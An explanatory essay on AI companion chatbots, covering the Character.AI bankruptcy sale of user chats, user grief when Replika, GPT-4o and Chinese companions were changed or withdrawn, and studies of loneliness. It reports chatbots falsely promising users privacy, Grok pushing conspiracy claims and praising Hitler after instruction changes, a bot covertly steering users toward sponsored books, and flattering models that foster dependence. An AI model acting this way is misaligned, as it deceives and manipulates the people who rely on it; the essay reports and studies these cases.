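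The company updated the policy on 1 July 2026 while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The US Trustee called the policy ambiguous and asked for earlier versions, to see whether the company had warned users that their information could be transferred in a sale. A version dated August 2025 already let the company disclose "certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, has a copy of the same clause. It is less clear what users agreed to before August 2025 and whether "certain information" includes a person's whole chat history.

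The states also cite the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." To an ordinary reader, an auction looks like such a sale. The company has an answer here too, because California's own privacy act does not treat the transfer of personal data to a new owner along with the business as a sale. That exception assumes that the new owner will follow the act, and it requires notice before the owner uses the data in a materially different way. It therefore does more to help Character.AI defend the transfer than to defend a contract in which the buyer takes on no privacy duties.

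Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley before the contract was signed that the old policy would bind a new owner unless users agreed to changes. The attorneys general, however, read the proposed terms as letting the buyer disregard that policy. If Saubestre is right about the general rule, the court could settle the matter by including that rule in its order.

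The sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is the nearest precedent. Its privacy policy had also disclosed that customers' data might be transferred in a sale. Several states objected, and an ombudsman recommended asking each customer to opt in. Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co* records that the court allowed the $305 million sale in 2025. But that buyer, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, had agreed to keep the privacy policy and strengthen it. Smirks and Pangs has said through Character.AI's announcement that it will maintain "high safety and privacy standards". If it intends to do so, it could easily put that commitment in the contract.

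The chatbots had also promised users privacy. The US Trustee's filing describes one that told a user it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it promised that their words would stay "just between you and me". The sale contract depends on transferring the chats without asking users again.

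Character.AI can reply that it labels its characters as fictional. That defence is fair when a pirate character promises buried treasure, but poor when a user steps out of the story to ask who will see what she writes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which said it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The ruling does not bind a court in Delaware, but its reasoning is sensible. Only the operator can make Milo's assurance true, and it can instruct Milo not to give it.

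How a new owner might use the chats is mostly conjecture. The Consumer Federation of America has warned the court that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit them (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). Character.AI insists that it is not selling to a data buyer and that Smirks and Pangs will run the app. But a buyer could run the app at first and exploit the chats later, since it would still own them if the app failed to make money. Jones adds that the models themselves may derive from data that the company had no right to use, and wants the sale to wait until the court knows whether they do. If the judge excluded the chats from the sale but not the models, the buyer would still get whatever the models had retained from training on the chats.

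### Why a confession differs from a click

Advertisers have tracked people across the web for decades, and browsing data can be very revealing. Someone who looks up an addiction clinic three nights in a row has disclosed a good deal without writing to anyone. Chats differ from browsing data partly in degree, but emotional disclosure also differs in three other ways that may justify treating chats differently.

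When users confess something to a companion app, they often explain it too. A user's browser history might suggest that she drinks, but her chats record when she started, what she blames, whom she is hiding it from and which kinds of comfort work on her. The last item may be the most useful to somebody who wants to influence her. It is also the hardest for her to change, since she can't replace a fear of being ignored the way she can replace a stolen card number.

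Unlike a web browser, a companion chatbot draws out some of the data it collects by asking questions, such as how the user's evening went. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people disclosed more as the days passed, especially to a chatbot that remembered them. The operator therefore influences how much there is to collect, and the user's choice to share is less independent than her choice to visit a website.

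Removing names from a long conversation protects the user less than removing them from a list of purchases. Saubestre points out that detailed chats over several months can identify people even without their names. Someone who knows the family may recognize a user from a town, a sister's job and a quarrel at Easter.

Chats are less reliable than clicks in one respect, because people make things up in them. A user may play a murderer for an evening, or try out a version of herself that she later drops. These inventions protect her only if whoever reads the archive allows for them. A software profile that treats her fiction as fact could harm her more than an accurate one.

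### How much of this does memory need?

Operators can fairly reply that users want a companion that remembers them, and it can't remember an event without storing something about it. The Replika users who felt heard when the bot asked about an earlier event benefited from stored data. A rule that deleted every conversation at midnight would protect Dana's secrets, but her companion wouldn't remember her the next morning.

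But the argument justifies keeping much less data than operators keep. For Milo to ask after her sister, the app needs a few notes that it can find when they are relevant. It doesn't need years of full chat transcripts, permission for contractors to read them, or an advertising profile. Training on her messages may improve the next model for everyone, but the operator could ask for her consent to that separately. When a company gives "to provide and improve our services" as the reason for all of these, it uses the popularity of memory to get consent for the other uses.

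Some users want the complete record so they can reread old conversations, or because they value it as a keepsake. That gives them a claim to keep or export it, but it is not a reason to let the operator use it.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Character.AI justifies transferring user information with the platform by saying that people can then keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a serious point for someone who talks to a character every night. She might well be furious with the attorneys general if they won and her character lost its memory of their conversations.

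Preserving companions is a poor reason for transferring the accounts of people who have left. The company reported about 12 million monthly users worldwide, while the sale covered more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Even if every active user were American and had one account, about nine million accounts would go unused in a given month. Many of those accounts probably belong to people with no companion left to preserve, although the user figure is undated and a month's absence doesn't prove that someone has left for good.

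Saubestre's proposal to make customers opt in before their data goes to the buyer would separate the two groups fairly well. The app could ask each user the next time she opened it. Those who want their companion to remember them would see the question within days, and the people who never came back would not have their old confessions sold. The buyer would get a smaller archive and might pay less, leaving less money for creditors. Asking would also take time, and Character.AI told the court that it could not afford a much longer process. But the company could have avoided most of the delay by asking users while it was still looking for a buyer, when it was revising its privacy policy anyway.

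## What happens when the company changes or withdraws a companion

Dana can limit what the operator learns about her by telling Milo less, but she can't control how the operator changes Milo. After a single update, what she has learned about Milo over a year may no longer be true.

### Five kinds of change, and which of them show

The easiest way for the operator to change a companion is to add a line to its instructions, which takes effect with the next message. Replacing the model changes the companion more, though Milo keeps its name and its stored memories of Dana. The operator can also keep the same model and add a filter that blocks certain replies or sends certain messages to a different model. A new owner can make any of these changes, and Character.AI's users may soon experience this. The operator can also close the service.

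| Change | What the user sees | Can she detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Different opinions, tone or habits | Seldom, unless the change is crude or the operator publishes it |
| New model | A different manner and different mistakes | Often after a big replacement, seldom after a small update |
| New filter | Stock refusals, or a change of voice on some subjects | Usually when it refuses, less surely when another model answers |
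| New owner | Perhaps nothing at first | Only from a notice or the news |
| Closure | No companion | Always, but sometimes only on the day |

Small changes are hard to detect because a language model picks its words partly at random, so Milo's answers vary even without an update. Suppose Milo used to take Dana's side 70% of the time, and an update raises this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, she would need to record about 290 comparable answers before the update and another 290 after it. Without such records, she could easily think Milo had changed when it hadn't, or miss a real change.

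Some operators announce even small updates. According to its release notes, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses on 10 February 2026 without renaming the model. Users who didn't read the notes could detect the change only from the replies. Software developers who pay for direct access to OpenAI's models can often choose a dated version that stays fixed, but ordinary ChatGPT users have no similar option.

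### Replika's change of February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play worldwide, though subscribers had been paying for it. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered advances with "let's change the subject". Users wrote on Reddit of heartbreak and rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. Seven weeks later Replika let people who had joined before February turn erotic role-play back on.

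In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. Posts containing phrases that suggest mental distress, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321.

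Software sorted the posts by emotion, and two of the researchers checked its labels by reading 100 posts it had marked as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness outright, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Many users were evidently grieving, though the software overcounted them. The figures don't show how common grief was among all Replika users, since people whose companion still suited them had less reason to post.

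To separate mourning from annoyance, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they were fond of no longer existed. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika averaged 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand, 55 for a favourite video-game character and 75 for a pet. Yet people expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a favourite app or car. Participants were predicting their reactions, and the company's chief executive had helped recruit them through its official forums, which probably attract devoted users.

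De Freitas and colleagues then tested why people mourn by asking 320 users of various companions to imagine an update that either made their companion cold and rejecting or left it unchanged. Mourning averaged 51 after the cold update and 8 after no change. The results fitted the explanation that people mourn because they feel the original companion has gone, which the researchers call identity discontinuity. Offering to restore the old version reduced mourning after the cold update from 51 to 39. But among people whose companion had not changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a change they couldn't see.

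Improvements can also disturb people. In another imagined update, the companion became better at understanding emotions, and mourning rose slightly, from 14 to 21. When the upgrade allowed it to be in love with 600 other users at once, mourning reached 40. Earlier psychological research suggests that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by character than by memory. If so, an operator that moves Dana's memories to a new model may preserve the part of Milo that matters less to her.

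### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the old model for most users. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that ChatGPT would make clearer which model was answering (Willison, 2025). Altman described users' attachment to particular models as "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal, VentureBeat reported.

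Users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In September 2025 they noticed that the replies changed when a conversation turned emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model mid-conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked. OpenAI had announced this safety measure in general terms at the start of the month, but many people learned of it from the change in tone.

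OpenAI gave its final notice on 29 January 2026, fifteen days before the retirement. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 of every 100 million daily users. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports campaigners' objection that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all and that ChatGPT kept moving everyone else to newer models. The 0.1% therefore counts only people who had the option and kept using it, and more people may have wanted the model.

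The campaign to save GPT-4o, known by the hashtag #keep4o, has left an unusually large public record. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". People were also angry about losing the choice. Of the posts that described the change in words such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about choice. But the first group had only 31 posts, and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts.

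*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts made under the hashtag by 6,270 accounts until March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, and about 28% said that nothing else was an adequate substitute. The most common theme, at 15% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could still trust the company. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified the posts. Because people who post under a campaign's hashtag are its supporters, these percentages describe the campaign rather than ChatGPT's users as a whole.

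De Freitas reports a later comparison of the two episodes. Both caused a backlash on Reddit, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often said that the companion's whole persona had gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. That fits the idea that how much a change hurts depends more on the user's bond with the chatbot than on the type of product.

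The protests have continued on a small scale. About thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in February 2026, and a petition had 23,930 signatures by October. 量子位 describes how the campaigners' demands have shrunk from restoring the model to publishing its weights, and then to a promise not to delete them. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies seldom delete retired models. GPT-4o therefore probably still exists, but its admirers can't use it. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that ChatGPT users were complaining again in November 2026, this time about the retirement of GPT-5.6.

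### The companions deleted in China

Chinese users lost their companions more completely when several of the country's largest technology companies chose to close their companion features. New rules against services that encourage emotional dependence had taken effect on 15 July 2026. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye to him and cried for days.

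Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion feature at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them on 15 October. Users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move because the two apps' servers aren't connected. Li, one of the users, tried the alternative and said it wasn't the same. Others uploaded their old chats to rival apps, hoping to revive their partners.

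One user's story suggests that people can grieve for a companion even if it was bad for them. A woman surnamed Chen modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the conversations became an addiction and made it harder to get over him. When the character disappeared, she grieved, paid for a copy on another platform, and said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

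### How Grok's opinions changed

In all these cases users could tell that something had changed. A change in a chatbot's opinions may be harder to spot, and it can happen quickly. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began to publish the instructions.

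That July, xAI itself told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI withdrew the instructions and apologised, saying they had been active for 16 hours. *The New York Times* later described another case from the same month. Grok had answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead.

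People caught these changes because Grok was replying in public, where thousands of readers could compare its answers. Also in July, xAI added Ani, an animated companion, to the Grok app. Nothing in these episodes shows that xAI changed Ani's politics. If it had, each user would have seen only their own conversation and might have attributed a new opinion to Ani's mood.

### Could an operator quietly steer its users?

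A company can change a chatbot's opinions, and there is some evidence that users can adopt the new ones. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and its suggestions shifted both what they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot with hidden instructions nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with a search page.

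But neither experiment involved people attached to the chatbot, and it is uncertain how much a bond would add to its influence. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no reliable difference to how far a chatbot swayed people, though a warm tone in one reply creates much less of a bond than two years with Milo. The pleading farewells that De Freitas studied kept people talking but did not necessarily change their minds.

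The bigger effect of attachment may be that it makes leaving hard. If losing Milo would hurt Dana more than putting up with a new habit of recommending products or politicians, she will probably stay even if she notices the habit. The operator can then make Milo worse for her, as long as leaving would still hurt more. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu classified were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, as we would expect if people felt unable to switch. This is weak support, because a campaign to keep a model also attracts people who don't want another one.

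The ability to influence users quietly is therefore well established. Attachment plausibly adds to that power, but the evidence for this is much weaker. A public record of instructions would help, as it did with Grok, though it wouldn't reveal a bias that further training put in the weights.

### Could attached users keep a faulty model running?

The opposite worry is that users will have too much power over the operator. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Knox likewise lists a tendency to make users protective of them among the traits that might make companions harmful. A model that flatters people will acquire defenders even if nobody designed it to, and those defenders may be the people least able to see what is wrong with it.

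GPT-4o is the main case. OpenAI had withdrawn one excessively flattering update to it, and said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. But after protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days and kept it available for another six months. During that time, several families alleged in lawsuits that GPT-4o had contributed to deaths (Small, 2026). In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

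How much harm those six months did is unclear. The Decoder reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, has compiled roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, so it would appear in most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models. Its defenders also included people who used it for work, and many were paying customers, whom a company might try to keep whether or not they were attached to the model. In its retirement notice, OpenAI cites low use and better replacements, and doesn't describe the model as unsafe.

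So attached users can delay a withdrawal, but in this case they couldn't prevent it. The delay might be longer at a small company that earns most of its income from the users who are protesting. Fortune (2026) describes people who got around the withdrawal by setting up their own version of GPT-4o, using the access that OpenAI still sold to developers.

### Friends leave too, and products change

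A defender of operators can reply that this is part of life. Friends move away or die, and shops stop selling things people love. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, it brought the old one back within three months after protests, but few people would conclude from this that a company must never change a drink. A company also has to be able to correct an unsafe model. If Milo were encouraging a user to stop taking her medication, her fondness for Milo would be no reason to leave it unchanged.

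The reply defeats any claim that grief alone shows an operator has done wrong, but it is a weaker defense of how operators make changes. A company can secretly change a companion in a way that nobody can change a human friend, and correcting a model seldom requires secrecy. Replika had 20 days to meet the Italian regulator's requirements, but it removed the feature from consenting adults everywhere without telling them. In an emergency, a company may have to act first, but it can still explain itself the same day. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) observes that no platform has yet designed an ending for these relationships, although operators know that every model will eventually be retired.

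### Would people trust the new version less?

Dana should trust Milo less after a major change, and somewhat less even if she only suspects one. If there is a 10% chance each month that the operator substantially changes Milo without her noticing, the chance that she still has the same Milo after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

Angry posts can't show whether people make this adjustment. Someone who writes that she no longer trusts OpenAI may keep taking ChatGPT's advice, while someone who has stopped trusting it may leave without posting. Researchers would need to compare what the same people do before and after a change.

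An operator planning a real update could do this by giving it to a random half of its users a month early. In each group, it would tell a random half which version they had, and tell the others nothing until the end. Before and after the update, everyone would take the kind of test proposed earlier, in which some of the chatbot's answers are harmlessly wrong. Researchers would count how often people accepted an answer without checking it.

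If people with the new version checked more even without being told about the update, they would be noticing the change themselves. If only those who knew about the update checked more, people would need an announcement, because using the chatbot would not be enough to alert them. If nobody checked more, people would be transferring their trust to whatever had the same name and face. The researchers should continue for several weeks, because well-calibrated trust would recover only as the new version proved reliable.

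They should also ask about the company separately from the companion. After Replika's change, much of the anger in users' posts appeared alongside words such as "company" and "refund", while some people wrote fondly of the companion they had lost. Dana might blame the operator for what happened to Milo but still trust Milo as much as before, which would leave her just as exposed to the operator's next change.

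## Whether users end up better or worse off

People who grieve when a companion is withdrawn evidently valued it, but it may still have left them worse off. Some studies report that companions relieve loneliness, while others report that users grow lonelier. Differences in how long the studies lasted, whom they compared, and what they measured explain much of this apparent conflict.

Psychologists define loneliness as the unpleasant sense of having less social connection than one wants. Researchers can ask people whether they feel this way at the moment or in their lives generally. A user could feel less lonely after half an hour with an AI companion and still have nobody to ring in a crisis.

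### Relief after a conversation

The evidence of benefit is strongest for how users feel in the moment. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and asked them to rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| How they spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
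| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a person did, although the person was another paid stranger rather than a friend. The groups were small, with 32 to 58 people each. The fall after YouTube, in a group of 37, could be real or due to chance, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that a chatbot works better than videos.

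A larger experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots built on the same model. A warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant told to stay formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1. A bot that could only convert units and help with sums and grammar made no reliable difference. People felt far more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100), and this statistically accounted for most of the companion's larger effect on loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues got the same result when they asked about loneliness only afterwards, which partly addresses the concern that being asked beforehand might lead participants to guess that the researchers hoped to see it fall.

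In a week-long version of the study, about 300 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while about 360 others only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session. After their sessions, the users were less lonely than the comparison group, although on three of the seven days the difference could have been due to chance.

The relief doesn't seem to have built up from one day to the next. In the published analysis, users' loneliness fell by 0.92 points a day when measured after a session and by 1.35 when measured before one. Even the larger decline was no faster than that of the comparison group, which had no chatbot and whose loneliness fell by 1.42 points a day, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring.

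Relief that wears off overnight can still be worthwhile, but it also brings people back each day, which benefits an operator that depends on renewals. A week is too short to show the effects of years of use.

Some users report much larger benefits. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika in late 2021, and published the results in 2024 as *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. The students were lonelier than typical students and felt strongly supported by Replika. Thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports are serious, but they are the students' own accounts, with no comparison group. Students who found Replika unhelpful would mostly have left the app before the survey. The survey also covers an older generation of chatbots.

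### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a professional-sounding voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned them to discuss a set personal topic, a set impersonal one or anything they liked.

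Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between versions. For the same amount of use, people who talked with either voice ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own, but less dependent. The effects on loneliness were a few hundredths of a point on a 1-to-4 scale.

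Even these results reflect some of the self-selection that random assignment is meant to remove, because Fang and colleagues compared people "for the same amount of use", and participants chose how long to use the chatbot. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people who typed did so for 4.4. Someone who types to ChatGPT for ten minutes is therefore more unusual than someone who talks to it for ten, and may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

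Their most alarming result is that people who used the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, but this is a correlation, since nobody had assigned them to use it longer. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard this is to interpret. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09). Longer use was associated with a fall in socialising over the month (r = −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people). But people who socialised little at the start tended to socialise more by the end, so their starting level can't by itself explain why heavy users socialised less. Events during the month still could. For example, if a friend moved away in the second week, a participant might both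 go out less and talk to ChatGPT more.

"Heavy" use in the trial was also low compared with the two hours a day that Character.AI reported for its users. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent 28. Seven in ten participants had never used a companion app, and 1,558 of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion.

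One result appears to contradict the UK trial, but the two studies used different comparisons and questions. In the UK trial, Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations made people more reliant on the chatbot, and that a month with a warm one brought no lasting gain in well-being. They compared personal topics with politics and asked whether people wanted to bring their problems to the AI. The American researchers compared personal topics with a free choice of topic and asked about distress at being without the chatbot. Both results could hold, since someone can want a chatbot's advice without being distressed when it is unavailable.

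### A companion against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health, or relationships with family and friends.

With about 90 people in each group, however, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.4 of a standard deviation. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the gap between users and the comparison group was only about 0.14 on some days. This trial would probably miss an effect that small, so its finding of "no difference" means only that there was no large difference in either direction.

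During the first two weeks, people with the companion reported increasingly wanting to connect with others. This is weak evidence against the fear that companions make people want human company less, though people may also want company more because they are getting less of it.

### Loneliness over a year

Longer studies have had to follow people who chose for themselves whether to use chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries about their loneliness and chatbot use four times in a year. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness. On a broader and steadier measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more,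 but increased use did not reliably predict feeling less connected.

Chatbot use may affect a passing sense of isolation without changing how connected people are. Or the first result may be a fluke, since the study was exploratory and had more than one measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says only that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. Measuring chatbot use before loneliness helps establish the order of events, but another event could still cause both. For example, a break-up in March might lead someone to use a chatbot in April and also make them lonelier in June than they were at first.

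*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to match people who had started using a companion with similar people who hadn't, then compared how each group's writing changed. The companion users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. Because the matching relied on past posts, it couldn't account for events that people hadn't posted about, such as a divorce.

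### People who use Character.AI for company

Two studies led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford looked at people who already used a companion app. The first, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), covers 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. More intensive users reported higher well-being. But the 12% who used the app mainly for companionship reported well-being about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than other users with the same intensity of use. The gap was wider among those who used the app more intensively or confided in it more.

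Both findings can be true because people do very different things on Character.AI. For example, someone who spends two hours writing an adventure story with a cast of characters is pursuing a hobby. The measure of intensity also includes a question about whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots, so it partly reflects enthusiasm, and cheerful people may be more enthusiastic.

Each person answered the survey once, so the results can't show whether companionship lowered well-being or low well-being led people to seek companionship. Some details suggest that low well-being came first. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come for company. People in distress also have more to confide, and among the 237 users who shared their chats, the most revealing conversations were mostly about emotional distress, with 18% concerning suicidal thoughts. Zhang and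 colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, mentions only the possibility that companions cause harm.

The survey casts doubt on the hope that AI companions make up for missing friends. If they did, the link between having few friends and low well-being should be weaker among people who use the app for company, but the researchers found no sign of this.

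For the second study, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Their main result is an indirect effect, which they obtained by multiplying two links:

indirect effect = (link from earlier use to later use) × (link from later use to later well-being)

In standard deviations, the products were −0.03 for intensity of use and −0.02 each for companionship and self-disclosure. A user who began one standard deviation above average in intensity would score 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route. That is a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale, too little for anyone to notice in their own life.

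The researchers found no significant direct effect of app use on well-being a year later, once they accounted for earlier well-being and later use. The case for harm therefore rests on the link between later use and later well-being, which they measured in the same survey. The association also weakened when they gave more weight to earlier use and less to current use. We would expect this if people turn to the app when they feel low, though a harm that acts quickly would produce the same pattern.

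According to the paper's subtitle, companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". Heavier users reported spending less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person reported higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of roughly −0.02. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after people's use of the app rose.

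Dana's case could have three explanations. She might have seen less of her sister because Milo took up her evenings. She might have quarrelled with her sister first, then turned to Milo because her Sundays were empty. Or she might have become depressed, which made her both avoid people and talk to Milo. In all three cases, she would report heavy use of Milo, little company and low well-being in the survey. But taking Milo away would lead her to see more of her sister only in the first case.

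Drop-out also makes the findings less certain. About 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform and could not receive an invitation. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to take part again. If the missing people included many happy heavy users, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it relies on assumptions about people who never answered. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using the app, so leaving is possible for many users.

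### Why the findings differ

Set side by side, the studies contradict each other less than their headlines do.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes, and a week | Other activities, or only answering questions | Less loneliness after each conversation |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No reliable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Very small differences; heavier users did worse |
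| Folk and Dunn | A year | The same people at other times | More loneliness on one measure, no reliable change on another |
| Zhang and colleagues, first study | One survey | Other Character.AI users | Lower well-being among those who came for company |
| Zhang and colleagues, second study | About a year | Other Character.AI users | Very small indirect effects |

Experiments lasting minutes or days have found benefits, but most of the evidence of harm comes from longer studies in which people chose how much to use a chatbot. Because the studies differ in both length and method, we can't tell whether companions become worse for people over time or whether the longer studies mostly reflect who uses them. A companion could also give someone relief every evening while slightly reducing how much human company they have by the end of the year.

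Results also depend on which outcome a study measures, so defenders and critics of AI companions could cite different findings about the same people. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the chatbot as a tool to those who felt closely bonded with it. Users in the closer groups felt much more cared for in the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness.

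### Who seems to gain and who to lose

A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), Liu and colleagues looked for separate groups among regular companion users. They found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness, so the time a person spends is a poor guide to how they are doing. Signs of compulsive use were strongest in two groups with moderate or strong ties to their companions. One group was lonely, and the researchers described the other as "fulfilled" but dependent.

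The activity the companion replaces is probably a better guide. Dana loses little by spending an hour with Milo if she would otherwise have watched television, but a good deal if she would have called her sister. On present evidence, the people most likely to gain are those who lack company for reasons a chatbot didn't cause, such as illness or caring for relatives, and who use it for relief or as a step towards other people. Those most likely to lose are people with few friends who make it their main company, confide in it heavily and let other contacts lapse.

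Most of the support for this is correlational. One piece comes from a randomised experiment, in which Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations with a chatbot reduced socialising among people who already did little of it. The effect was tiny, and the result was one of many comparisons. If the finding is right, the people who most need relief would also have the most to lose from seeking it in a chatbot.

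### Deaths and lawsuits

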